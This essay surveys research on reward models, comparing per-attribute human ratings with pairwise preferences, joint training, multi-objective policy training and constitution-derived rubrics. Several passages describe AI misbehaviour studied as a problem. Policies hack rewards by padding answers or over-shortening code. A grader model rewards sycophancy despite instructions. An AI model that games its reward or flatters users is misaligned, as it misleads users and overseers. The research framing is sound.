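Developers could save money by having annotators read faster, but the ratings might suffer. In an experiment on pairwise preferences by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same annotators checked three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. Each set then helped to train a reward model, starting from one with an average benchmark score of 71.0:

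| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and the qualities a good answer should have | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a full checking protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gap between 71.4 and 72.1 could easily come from the data. The gain from the full protocol is too large to explain this way. Under this protocol, annotators had to use a search engine when a task involved checking facts, and had a language model run code to see whether it worked. Liu and colleagues don't give times for the three conditions, but the extra checking presumably made each judgement slower. In the formula, they got better data by increasing *R*, which also makes the time for each extra rating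 a smaller share of the total.

Some answers need an expert to check them, an expense HelpSteer2 largely avoided by leaving out code and languages other than English. Wang and colleagues included both in HelpSteer3-Preference and required annotators to have a relevant degree for questions about science, technology, engineering and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for the 13 non-English languages. Two vendors supplied more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions for 40,476 pairs of answers.

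HelpSteer3-Preference kept three annotations of each pair, or about 121,000 in all. That is 19 per annotator, compared with about 64 in HelpSteer2, so recruitment and training cost more per annotation even at the same wage. For example, if screening and training took one hour per annotator at $20, they would add about $1.05 to each annotation in HelpSteer3-Preference and $0.31 in HelpSteer2.

Rare subjects make this problem worse. Indonesian accounts for 2.1% of the multilingual pairs, or about 170, and Bash, a language for operating-system commands, for 1.0% of the code pairs, or about 90. Each language still needs at least three qualified people. Annotators also had more to read, since a conversation and two answers average about 6,000 characters, compared with 3,700 in HelpSteer2-Preference.

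HelpSteer3-Preference asked annotators for one preference and a justification of one or two sentences, with no attribute ratings. The need for 6,400 people therefore came from the range of subjects and languages, and developers who collect only pairwise preferences face the same need. Rating attributes separately might lower the cost a little, since a programmer could rate correctness while a lower-paid annotator rates verbosity, though both would have to read the answer.

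Dividing the rating between a specialist and a generalist saves money only when reading takes little time. Suppose the specialist earns $60 an hour and the generalist $20. Under the long assumptions above, the cost is $3.83 if the specialist rates all five attributes, and $4.50 if the specialist rates only helpfulness and correctness and the generalist rates the other three. Under the short assumptions, the same split lowers the cost from $2.17 to $1.67.

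### Changing the attributes or the models

It is much cheaper to include an attribute from the start than to add it later. An annotator who is already rating an answer needs only *t* more seconds to rate another attribute, but one who returns later has to reread the answer and needs *R* + *t*. Under the long assumptions, the attribute takes 10 seconds at the start and 190 seconds later. For 128,000 annotations, it would cost about $7,000 at the start and $135,000 later. Under the short assumptions, it would cost $14,000 at the start and $36,000 later.

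The same applies when developers redefine an attribute. If they split correctness into accuracy and completeness, they can't tell from the old ratings which of the two was at fault when an answer scored 2. Someone has to reread the answer, unless annotators also ticked boxes for specific faults, as they did for HelpSteer2.

Choosing good attributes also takes work before the main annotation begins. CH-Wang and colleagues had three people mark 100 answers and explain each mark in their own words, then grouped the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Four annotators then ticked boxes in the main study. A pilot like this costs the same regardless of the size of the final dataset.

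Pairwise preferences don't need a fixed list of attributes, but they still depend on instructions about what makes an answer better. Annotators comparing code for HelpSteer3-Preference were instructed to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an established style. Someone who wanted older preferences to reflect those criteria would have to collect them again. The new criteria would be harder to notice than a new attribute, because the dataset would still have one preference per pair.

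New models add to the cost of both kinds of data. As models improve, ratings of older models' answers can become less useful. HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference came out within 16 months, each with a new set of answers. HelpSteer's answers came from a single model, and HelpSteer3-Preference's came from 17. The list of attributes can also become outdated. By the time of HelpSteer2, few answers were incoherent, but annotators were still spending time rating coherence.

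To add an attribute, developers could start by rating only a subset of the dataset, because a model like ArmoRM can skip missing ratings. Rating 5,000 answers would take 30,000 human annotations if the developers kept three for each answer and discarded half of the total. That would cost about $32,000 under the long assumptions and $8,000 under the short ones. Using a language model to rate the answers would avoid most of this labour, but the developers would still need some human ratings to check its work.

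## Whether attribute ratings improve the reward model and the policy

Attribute ratings always add to the cost of annotation, so developers have reason to ask what they gain besides a score broken down by attribute. The ratings might help the reward model rank answers more accurately or train a better policy. Leaderboards can't show whether they do either, because published reward models differ in their base models, prompts and annotators as well as in their labels.

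### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

HelpSteer2's annotators stated a preference between two answers just after rating both, so Wang and colleagues could train reward models on either kind of label from the same dataset. They started every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They used the preferences that annotators had actually stated, because preferences calculated from ratings had worked poorly in early trials. These are some of the scores on RewardBench:

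| Training labels | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Preferences, ordinary loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with scaled loss | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

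The match isn't perfect. Filtering left 6,766 training pairs, which cover at most 13,532 answers, while the ratings cover about 20,000.

The scaled loss uses the strength of each preference, *m*, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". An older alternative, the margin loss, puts the same number inside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r_1 - r_2 - m)$$

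Here *r*₁ is the reward for the preferred answer and *r*₂ the reward for the other. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data, while the margin loss requires a wider gap between the rewards. When *m* is 3 and the gap is 0.8, both losses push the rewards apart with about the same force, measured by the slope of the loss (0.93 for the scaled loss and 0.90 for the margin loss). At a gap of 5, the scaled loss barely pushes (0.02), and the margin loss pushes six times as hard (0.12). The reward model trained with the margin loss scored 91.5, no better than the one trained with the ordinary loss.

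Most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. RewardBench has 2,985 questions. If two equally good models differed in correctness on 5% of them, their shares of correct answers would typically differ by about 0.4 points by chance, and by more than 0.8 points about one time in 20. The overall score averages four categories, which gives questions in the smaller categories more weight and probably makes chance differences larger. The 0.6-point gap between one attribute and five is therefore no evidence that the extra attributes do harm. The 2.2-point gap between the ordinary preference model and the best model in the table is harder to attribute to chance.

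The comparison is evidence against a large benefit from the extra attributes, at least on this benchmark. This is unsurprising, since helpfulness is already an overall rating and the other four attributes add little to it. A more informative experiment would train on the four specific attributes without helpfulness. If that model also scored about 93, the specific ratings could replace an overall judgement.

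Wang and colleagues interpret the 93.7 as a sign that ratings and preferences contain complementary information. The evidence is thin, because the same procedure gave 92.7 with the ordinary loss and 93.0 with the margin loss, neither of them better than the helpfulness model from which both started. They raised the 93.7 to 94.1 by extrapolation, moving the model's weights about one and a half times as far as preference training had, in the same direction. Neither version needed more than one attribute, so the result supports collecting both ratings and preferences rather than ratings on five attributes.

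### What joint training adds

SMORM trains a preference output and several attribute outputs on one shared backbone, and its results are more favourable to attributes. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, each output has a lower mean squared error after joint training than after training alone. The intuition is the same as for combining two measurements. If two thermometers have independent errors with variances of 4 and 1, the best weighted average of their readings has an error variance of 0.8, which is lower than either.

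The thermometers have to be in the same room, however. The proof assumes that a single ideal setting of the backbone suits both preferences and ratings. If annotators rewarded different things in the two tasks, joint training could pull the backbone away from what one output needs. A lower squared error also doesn't guarantee better rankings. A lemma in the paper connects the two through a bound,

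$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|P - P^{*}\big| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where *P* is the predicted probability that people prefer one answer and *P*\* is the true one. Lowering the right-hand side limits how bad the predictions can be on average, but the predictions themselves need not improve.

The measured gains are therefore more persuasive than the theory. For the base model Gemma 2B, with two billion parameters, these are the average RewardBench scores:

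| Training data and output used | 400,000 pairs, 240,000 answers rated by GPT-4 | 40,000 pairs, 20,000 answers rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences alone | 68.2 | 64.2 |
| Joint training, preference score | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Ratings alone | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| Joint training, attribute scores | 63.6 | 65.4 |

In the two settings, the preference score gained 4.6 and 6.8 points and the attribute scores gained 13.0 and 9.6, so the preferences helped the attribute scores more than the attribute ratings helped the preference score. Even after joint training, the attribute scores ranked answers less accurately than the preference score. A developer who used them to break the reward down by attribute would have lost between five and nine points of accuracy.

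The preference score could have improved because the jointly trained models were trained on more text, rather than because of the attributes. Their training data included 240,000 or 20,000 answers, depending on the setting, that were not in the preference-only models' data. In the smaller setting, more than half of the gain came from safety questions, where the score rose from 66.2 to 81.1. Converting the additional ratings into preference pairs and adding them to the preference-only training set would give a fairer baseline.

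Zhang and colleagues also gave an eight-billion-parameter SMORM a gating network like ArmoRM's, and it matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4. SMORM was trained on 20,000 rated answers and ArmoRM on about 585,000, which suggests that fewer ratings can be enough when preferences also train the backbone. However, SMORM started from a newer version of Llama and used different preference pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction in ratings is due to joint training.

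### Seven dimensions or twenty-one

*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models for answers about images and found that more attributes helped. Its model, VL-MDR, scores answers on 21 dimensions in seven groups, with dimensions such as object counting, geometry and privacy. For each prompt, a gate selects the three most relevant dimensions and a second component weights them.

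To measure what the dimensions contributed, Chen and colleagues trained five versions on the same 200,000 preference pairs and tested them on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judging answers about images:

| Version | Outputs | Preference labels for each dimension | Gate | Accuracy (%) | Average over categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 1 | No | No | 64.6 | 60.9 |
| Broad groups | 7 | Yes | Yes | 67.1 | 64.2 |
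| Unlabelled dimensions | 21 | No | Yes | 68.7 | 65.9 |
| No gate | 21 | Yes | No | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| Full model | 21 | Yes | Yes | 70.8 | 70.0 |

The full model beat the single score by 6.3 points and the seven broad groups by 3.7. The version with 21 outputs but no preference labels for them beat the single score by 4.2 points, slightly more than the seven labelled groups did. About two-thirds of the full model's improvement in accuracy over the single score therefore came from its structure.

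Labelling VL-MDR's outputs raised accuracy by 2.1 points over the unlabelled version, or by 4.0 when every category counts equally. The unlabelled version is close to the control that ArmoRM's published comparison lacked, but it kept the gate, which presumably still learned from labels for which dimensions apply to a prompt. A gate trained without those labels would make the test cleaner.

### Why the studies disagree

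People rated HelpSteer2's answers, while three large AI models labelled VL-MDR's pairs on each dimension. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if all three models agreed with the original preference about which answer was better overall. In the unfiltered data, all three dimension labels matched the overall judgement in 64% of cases, and none matched in only 0.5%. Labels this consistent are easy to learn from, but they would also consistently repeat any mistake that the models share.

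HelpSteer2 and VL-MDR also use different kinds of attributes. HelpSteer2's five apply to every answer, but most of VL-MDR's dimensions are skills or subjects that matter only for some prompts, such as reading a diagram or locating an object. Identifying a prompt as a counting question helps the model find errors in the answer, but an answer's verbosity is often little help in judging whether it is right.

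Room for improvement probably matters too. A two-billion-parameter model that scores 64% on RewardBench has much more to gain from new labels than a 70-billion-parameter model that already scores 93%. The image study also started from a low score, on a benchmark that is far from saturated.

A reward model can also score higher on a benchmark whose labels resemble those it was trained on. On RewardBench's Chat Hard category, the best model from the HelpSteer2 comparison scored 85.7 and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 91.4. Wang and colleagues found that the two were within 2.2 points of each other on the questions that people had labelled. Skywork led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those that GPT-4 had labelled, possibly because Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements.

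The same caution applies to the newer RewardBench 2, where ArmoRM scores 66.5, QRM 70.7 and a single-score Skywork model 71.8. The Skywork score shows that a model can do well without attributes, as does the 73.6 later reported for SARM, which also has none. The ranking doesn't show that attributes hold a model back, because ArmoRM is older than QRM and the Skywork model and was trained on different preference data. Either difference could account for the five points between ArmoRM and the Skywork model.

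### Ways to train a policy on several rewards

A multi-attribute reward could be more useful in training than a single score, even if it ranks answers no better. If the reward is a weighted sum of attribute scores, a developer can adjust the weights when the policy turns out too cautious or too wordy. This works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, but every new set of weights requires another training run.

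A developer can instead set a constraint, such as asking for the most helpful policy whose average safety score is at least 0.8. While the average is below 0.8, the algorithm raises the weight on safety. Once the policy meets the target, training can focus on improving helpfulness. The developer chooses a threshold rather than guessing a weight, but the threshold is meaningful only if a score of 0.8 represents roughly the same level of safety throughout training.

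The third approach puts the desired balance into the policy's input, so that one policy can serve users with different priorities. SteerLM does this by training the policy to imitate answers with known attribute values. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, do it with reinforcement learning. They write the user's weights in front of each prompt, vary the weights during training, and optimise two things: the weighted sum of the rewards and a penalty for straying from the requested balance. The penalty applies when

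$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{R},\, \mathbf{p}\big) > \phi$$

where **R** is the list of rewards, **p** is the list of weights and φ is the tolerated error. If a user asks for weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.025. With a tolerance below that, the penalty pushes the first reward up and the second one down. The weighted sum pushes both up, so the algorithm continually rebalances the two goals.

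This penalty compares rewards directly with weights, so the rewards must be on comparable scales. It can also discourage the policy from exceeding a target, although most users who care more about helpfulness than humour would not object to extra humour. But it addresses a weakness of weighted sums, which is that an attribute with a weight of 0.4 won't necessarily contribute 40% of the reward. In a small simulated task where an agent can fish or gather wood, He and colleagues trained separate agents with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and in most cases one of the two activities dominated the resulting behaviour.

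### When one objective improves at another's expense

A policy can raise its total reward while getting worse on one of the qualities that make it up. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this cross-objective interference and derive a rule for when it happens. For a small training step of size η,

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\; \mathrm{Cov}(r_m,\, s)$$

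where *r_m* is the reward for one objective and *s* is the combined reward. The covariance is over answers that the current policy might give to the same prompt. If answers with a high combined reward tend to be more accurate, accuracy rises. If they tend to be less accurate, it falls.

Take a policy that gives careful answers half the time and terse ones the other half, with these average rewards:

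| | Accuracy | Conciseness | Clarity | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Terse answers | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Terse answers have the higher combined reward, so training makes them more common. Accuracy starts at 0.5 and falls towards 0.4, even though it has a positive weight. If the other two weights are equal, careful answers become more common only when accuracy has more than 60% of the total weight.

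Lu and Jiang found the same pattern when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Final accuracy was 0.54 when they trained on accuracy alone and 0.36 when they weighted all three rewards equally. In the combined runs, accuracy rose to about 0.50 and then declined. The model still ended up more accurate than it began, so interference removed only part of the gain.

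They compared their own method of combining objectives with nine published ones on three small models. They defined interference as one objective falling well below its peak while another improves. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and the declining objective was always accuracy. But 18 of those 19 runs used one of the two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives, so the base model evidently matters at least as much as the method.

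The covariance rule explains only some of the declines. On the maths problems, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the combined reward was almost never negative. The rule is an approximation for a single small step, and it ignores effects that may build up over hundreds of steps.

The paper's own method, COVER, tracks each objective's covariance during training and raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. In one set of runs, final accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.44, while conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. By the end, accuracy received 74% of the total weight. In summarisation, equal weights had reduced summaries from 44 tokens to about four, and COVER did not prevent this collapse.

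The study used rewards suited to each task rather than one reward model with several rated attributes, but the covariance rule applies to any weighted sum. A developer who logs each attribute score separately could see accuracy start to fall in such a run, even though the total reward rises throughout. This works only if the accuracy score tracks accuracy, which the two correctness heads give reason to doubt.

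### Whether a verbosity score stops the policy from padding

Reward models tend to overrate longer answers, so policies often learn to write them. This is a common case of reward hacking, in which the policy exploits a flaw in the reward without doing the task better. Zhang and colleagues argue that using several attributes makes reward hacking harder, since a policy cannot maximise the total by improving helpfulness and neglecting everything else. This argument does not hold for a plain average, because a high score on one attribute can offset a low score on another. An answer that scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two attributes gets the same reward as one that scores 0.5 on both.

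A separate verbosity score also does not remove the effect of length from the other scores. For example, a reward might subtract 0.3 times the verbosity score because that cancelled the effect of length on helpfulness in a reference set. If the policy then learns a kind of padding that raises the helpfulness score by 0.5 for every point of verbosity, each extra point adds a net 0.2 to the reward, so the policy keeps padding. ArmoRM's fixed correction has the same weakness, because training can move the policy's answers away from those in the reference set.

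Zhang and colleagues tested ODIN, a reward model with one output for quality and another for length. They based both the policy and the reward model on Gemma 2B, and took the prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. They used a larger, seven-billion-parameter reward model as a proxy for human judgement. When PPO trained the policy on ODIN's reward, the larger model's scores fell, so separating out length had not prevented reward hacking. ODIN did somewhat better when it was used only to pick the best of several answers.

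SMORM did better in both tests. For this experiment, Zhang and colleagues used attribute ratings only for answers already in the preference data, so the gain can't come from additional answers. This is the paper's best evidence that attribute labels themselves make a reward harder to exploit. The reward that used only the preference score did about as well as the one that also included the attribute scores. The ratings seem to have helped by changing the backbone, and a developer could get that benefit from a reward with no decomposition.

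The advantage may be smaller in some settings. When the reward model was built on the seven-billion-parameter Mistral, ordinary training showed no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, although SMORM still scored higher. The stand-in for human judgement was also a reward model trained on preferences. If it too overrates long answers, it would fail to detect the failure that a verbosity score is supposed to prevent. Having people rate answers of controlled length would be a better test.

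Changing the preference data can make a reward model less sensitive to length, even without a verbosity score. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained one single-score model on English data and another on multilingual data, then tested both on RM-Bench. When the right and wrong answers were both short, each model chose correctly about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was long and the right one short, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%.

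The English reward model was more sensitive to length than the multilingual one, but it produced the better policy. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts for which a language model judges the answers, the original policy scored 62.4. Training it with the multilingual reward model raised the score to 69.8, while training it with the English one instead raised the score to 87.0. The two policies were trained on different prompts, and the judge may favour long answers, so the gap doesn't prove that sensitivity to length is harmless.

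Penalising length is also risky, because a policy can exploit a preference for short answers, just as it can exploit a preference for long ones. In Lu and Jiang's programming runs, a reward for conciseness helped shorten programs from 73 tokens to 19, while the share that passed their tests fell from 0.57 to 0.42.

A reward model that does better on benchmarks may also fail to produce a better policy. VL-MDR got 85.3% on one image benchmark, and a single-score Skywork model got 70.6%. Chen and colleagues used each to choose training pairs for the same policy. The two resulting policies scored almost the same, with 101.9 each on one test, 68.3 and 68.2 on a second, and 77.9 and 77.6 on a third.

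### What developers have disclosed

Nvidia has published more human attribute ratings than most developers, yet its recent papers train policies on a single score. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used their best preference model as the reward. Training with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, raised the policy's Arena Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0. Average answer length rose from about 1,730 to 2,200 characters. The policy's score on a test that corrects for length also rose from 38.1 to 57.6, so longer answers probably don't explain the whole gain.

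They recommend attribute models for selecting training data. With an attribute model, a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3 for correctness. The preference model's rewards have no fixed scale, and on RewardBench they ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. They recommend the preference model for reinforcement learning because it was slightly more accurate.

HelpSteer3-Preference continued in this direction. Wang and colleagues trained the paper's conventional reward models on overall preferences with the scaled loss, then used those models to train policies. But the guidelines in the paper's appendix required annotators to rate each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and helpfulness, and to explain the helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words, before comparing the two answers. The dataset is therefore a poor example of cheap, preference-only annotation,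 even though it contains only preferences and short justifications.

We can only infer why these reward models don't use the attribute ratings. One plausible reason is that five attributes did no better than one in the earlier comparison. Another is that the ratings were still useful during annotation because they made people examine each answer before choosing one. If so, collecting ratings could improve a reward model that isn't trained on them. Comparing the preferences of annotators who rated the answers first with those of annotators who didn't would test this.

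Evidence about other companies is more indirect. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists to annotate data in 2025. This shows that these companies valued expert judgement, but not whether the experts rated attributes, compared answers or wrote corrections. Lu and Jiang cite a 2025 report by the team behind Kimi, a family of Chinese language models, as an example of combining objectives with fixed weights. That is closer to a multi-attribute reward, but it doesn't prove that one reward model learned several attributes from human ratings, because the separate rewards can come from rule-based checks or several independent models.

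## Attribute scores without human attribute ratings

Language models provided many of the attribute ratings used to train ArmoRM, whereas the objection that such ratings cost too much assumes that people have to provide them. GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, which supplied 41% of ArmoRM's rated examples, while human annotators rated HelpSteer, which supplied only 6%. A language model also rated the answers in CodeUltraFeedback. Together, UltraFeedback and CodeUltraFeedback account for about half of the examples and ten of the 19 attributes.

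A language model can rate answers for far less than an annotator's wage. But someone still has to decide what it should look for, and someone should check whether its ratings are right.

### How GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, about a million ratings in all. Honesty here means that an answer expresses doubt when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Wang and colleagues, describing ArmoRM's data, list UltraFeedback's scale as 1 to 10, which doesn't match the scale used for these four attributes.

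The rating prompt defines each score, so GPT-4 doesn't have to supply its own standard. It shows all four answers together, which should keep the standard the same across them, and requires a written reason for each rating.

In a separate step, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer and gave it one overall score. Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each kind of rating, adding the same three human preference datasets to both. Across four test sets, the model trained on the average of the four attribute ratings predicted 71.0% of human choices, and the one trained on the overall score predicted 69.9%. Most of the difference came from one test set, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes may not be the cause, because GPT-4 rated attributes for four answers at once but gave overall scores one answer at a time.

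A model trained on UltraFeedback alone predicted 66.8% of human choices, so GPT-4's ratings contain information about what people prefer. However, this result concerns the average of the four ratings, so it doesn't show that the truthfulness ratings measure truthfulness.

### Faults in machine-made labels

A language model may rate answers written in its own style too highly. GPT-4 was one of the 17 models in UltraFeedback's pool, so about 24% of the prompts should include an answer that GPT-4 both wrote and rated. Cui and colleagues included models of different sizes from the same family so that one style of writing would appear in both good and bad answers. This makes style a poorer guide to quality, but it doesn't stop GPT-4 from overrating its own style. People could rate a sample of these answers to check for this bias. There would be evidence of it if GPT-4's ratings exceeded the human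 ratings by more on its own answers than on other models' answers.

A language model's mistakes also carry over into its ratings. If GPT-4 has learned a false claim, it will probably give a high truthfulness rating to an answer that repeats the claim. Asking it again won't help, because it is likely to make the same mistake and give the same rating. A reward model trained on these ratings will learn to score the false claim as truthful. Human annotators make mistakes too, but different people often make different ones, so some of the errors cancel when developers average their ratings.

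Licences can restrict what developers do with the labels. According to Wang and colleagues, all of ArmoRM's datasets permit research use, but only some, such as HelpSteer, permit commercial use. Companies that sell access to language models may also forbid customers to train competing models on those models' output. That restriction matters less to a university than to a company that wants to sell a chat assistant.

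### Thirteen questions and a regression

GPT-4's ratings replaced human ratings but left the rest of the training procedure as it was. It is also possible to do without trained attribute outputs and have a language model score each attribute whenever the reward model runs. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, wrote 13 questions about an answer, such as whether it is factual, easy to read, biased or too long. GPT-3.5 or Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model with three billion parameters, scored the answer on each question. A logistic regression then learned how to weight the scores from pairs of answers that people had compared:

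$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c \lambda_c\,\big(r_c(y_1) - r_c(y_2)\big)\Big)$$

Here *r_c* is the score on question *c*, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and λ*_c* is its weight. Suppose the first answer scores higher by 1 on helpfulness, 0.5 on readability and 1 on length, and the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3. The sum is 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.60.

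This model learns only 14 weights, one for each question and one for length, so it can't easily fit chance patterns in the data. To test this, Go and colleagues trained two of these compositional reward models on separate sets of 10,000 pairs, and did the same with two conventional ones. One model of each kind picked the best of up to 256 answers, and the other model of that kind scored its choice. As the number of answers grew, the two conventional models' scores drifted apart, while the two compositional models' scores stayed much closer.

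Go and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, and had Claude 2 compare the choice with a random answer from the same 16. They chose Claude because GPT-3.5 had supplied some of the scores and might have favoured its own preferences. These are the percentages of comparisons that the chosen answer won:

| Reward model | Anthropic helpfulness data | SHP (answers to forum questions) |
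|---|---|---|
| Compositional, scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0 | 67.2 |
| Compositional, scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2 | 58.0 |
| Conventional, based on Flan-T5-XL | 58.8 | 56.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the lower two rows, which use the same language model. They differ by a large margin on the Anthropic data, 15.4 points, but by only 1.6 points on SHP, which is less than the standard error of either figure. The GPT-3.5 row comes from a single round of sampling, and no people judged any of the answers.

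The method needs no human attribute ratings, but it still needs thousands of human preferences, and the researchers had to choose the 13 questions. One question is about helpfulness, which is close to asking whether the answer is good, so a large weight on it would explain little. The same is true of a large weight on the overall ratings among ArmoRM's attributes.

### From a constitution to 329 rubric items

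Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, extend this approach to several hundred questions and replace the human preferences with a language model's rankings. They start from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude, a long document describing how the model should behave, and build a reward from it in five steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 divides the constitution into sections and writes rubric items. Each item contains a quotation from the document, a definition of one behaviour, a scoring scale and notes for the grader.
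2. Other models test and revise the items. For example, they split an item on political balance into one for left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments, since a single scale can't distinguish an answer that develops both from one that develops neither.
3. The language model that is to be trained scores candidate answers on 89 of the 329 items. The other items hardly varied in the experiments.
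4. The same language model reads the whole constitution and ranks the answers to each prompt by repeatedly picking the best one left.
5. A linear model learns the weights that best predict these rankings.

With φ for the list of 89 scores, β for the weights and *S* for the answers still in the running, the probability of picking answer *y* next is

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{e^{\beta^\top \phi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{\beta^\top \phi(x,y')}}$$

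When only two answers are left, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For each of three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B), Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to about 800 rankings of two to nine answers. That is a small number of rankings, but Gemma alone produced about 2.35 million item scores for the experiments, far more than anyone would pay people to produce.

To change a model's behaviour, they adjusted some of the weights, selected the highest-scoring candidate answer for each training prompt and trained the model to imitate it. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved all three models to the right, even on political topics left out of the training data. Raising the weight on helpfulness for harmful requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful, as one would expect when the user asks for something dangerous.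 Adjusting this weight lets a developer choose a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without collecting new preferences.

### When the fitted weights reward the wrong thing

The constitution forbids Claude from being sycophantic, that is, from changing its judgement to please the user. Gemma was given the constitution before ranking the answers, yet the weight on sycophancy fitted to its rankings was positive, meaning it favoured sycophantic answers. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma passed its own bias into its labels, and decomposing the rankings into attribute weights exposed that bias.

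A developer can then correct the weight. If the weight on sycophancy is 0.2, an answer that scores 3 for sycophancy gains 0.6. Subtracting 0.5 from the weight makes it −0.3, and the same answer loses 0.9. Gaebler and colleagues applied penalties like this and measured how much a model's rating of a text changed when the user claimed to like it rather than dislike it. The change became substantially smaller in all three models, and the effect carried over from poems and mathematical solutions to arguments. They also penalised answers that move away from the user's opinion to seem independent, because a model might otherwise have learned to do that instead.

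Some of the gap remained even under the strongest penalty, partly because the grader makes mistakes. If it gives the more sycophantic of two answers the lower sycophancy score, a larger penalty makes the wrong choice more likely.

In a second experiment, Gaebler and colleagues tested whether the rubric could keep bias out of the reward. They altered preferences about job recommendations to increasingly favour gender stereotypes. Conventional reward models passed the bias on to the models trained with them, while the rubric-based reward changed little. The rubric has an item for treating men and women differently, but none for which sex benefits, so the reward has no direct way to learn a preference for stereotypes.

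The comparison was not quite even. The conventional reward models were trained further on 400 preference pairs, all from the altered job task. The rubric-based model used 200 such pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other tasks, which would have kept its weights more stable regardless of the rubric. Training the conventional models on the same mixture would show how much of the protection comes from the rubric.

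### What people still have to judge

Gaebler and colleagues collected no human ratings of attributes, but the reward still depends on people, who wrote the constitution, set the requirements for a good rubric item and decided which weights to change. One step also used human preferences, requiring revised items to keep the direction of the average difference between the preferred and rejected answers in Anthropic's data.

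The largest remaining task is to check whether the item scores are right. The model that scored the items also ranked the answers, so a good fit between scores and rankings may partly reflect shared mistakes. On prompts about harmful requests, the rewards based on Gemma and Qwen ranked answers about as similarly to conventional reward models as those models did to one another. The correlations for GPT-OSS were only 0.35 to 0.45, and all three agreed less with conventional models on the other tasks. Neither high nor low agreement shows whether the scores are right, because conventional reward models have faults too. Asking people to rate 50 answers on each of the 89 items would test the scores directly and take 4,450 ratings.

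The rubric decomposes the score more finely than ArmoRM does, but it does not provide feature-level attribution. A language model still assigns the score for overstating certainty, and the sum does not show which words led to it. Three of the 89 items come closer to feature-level attribution. For sycophancy, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, obtains a new answer and checks whether the judgement has changed. This intervention shows what caused the policy's judgement, but not what caused the grader's score.

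Because each model imitated the best answer from a fixed set, it had little opportunity to search for answers that exploit the rubric. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give it that opportunity, and Gaebler and colleagues list this among the limits of their results.

### Dimensions recovered from preferences

Rubrics require someone to name the attributes in advance. One can instead look for dimensions in existing preferences and name them afterwards. Decomposed reward models, introduced in 2025, do this with principal component analysis and need only pairwise preferences. For each pair, the method subtracts the rejected answer's hidden state from the preferred answer's. It then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can score new answers, and a developer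 can weight the directions to fit a particular group's choices.

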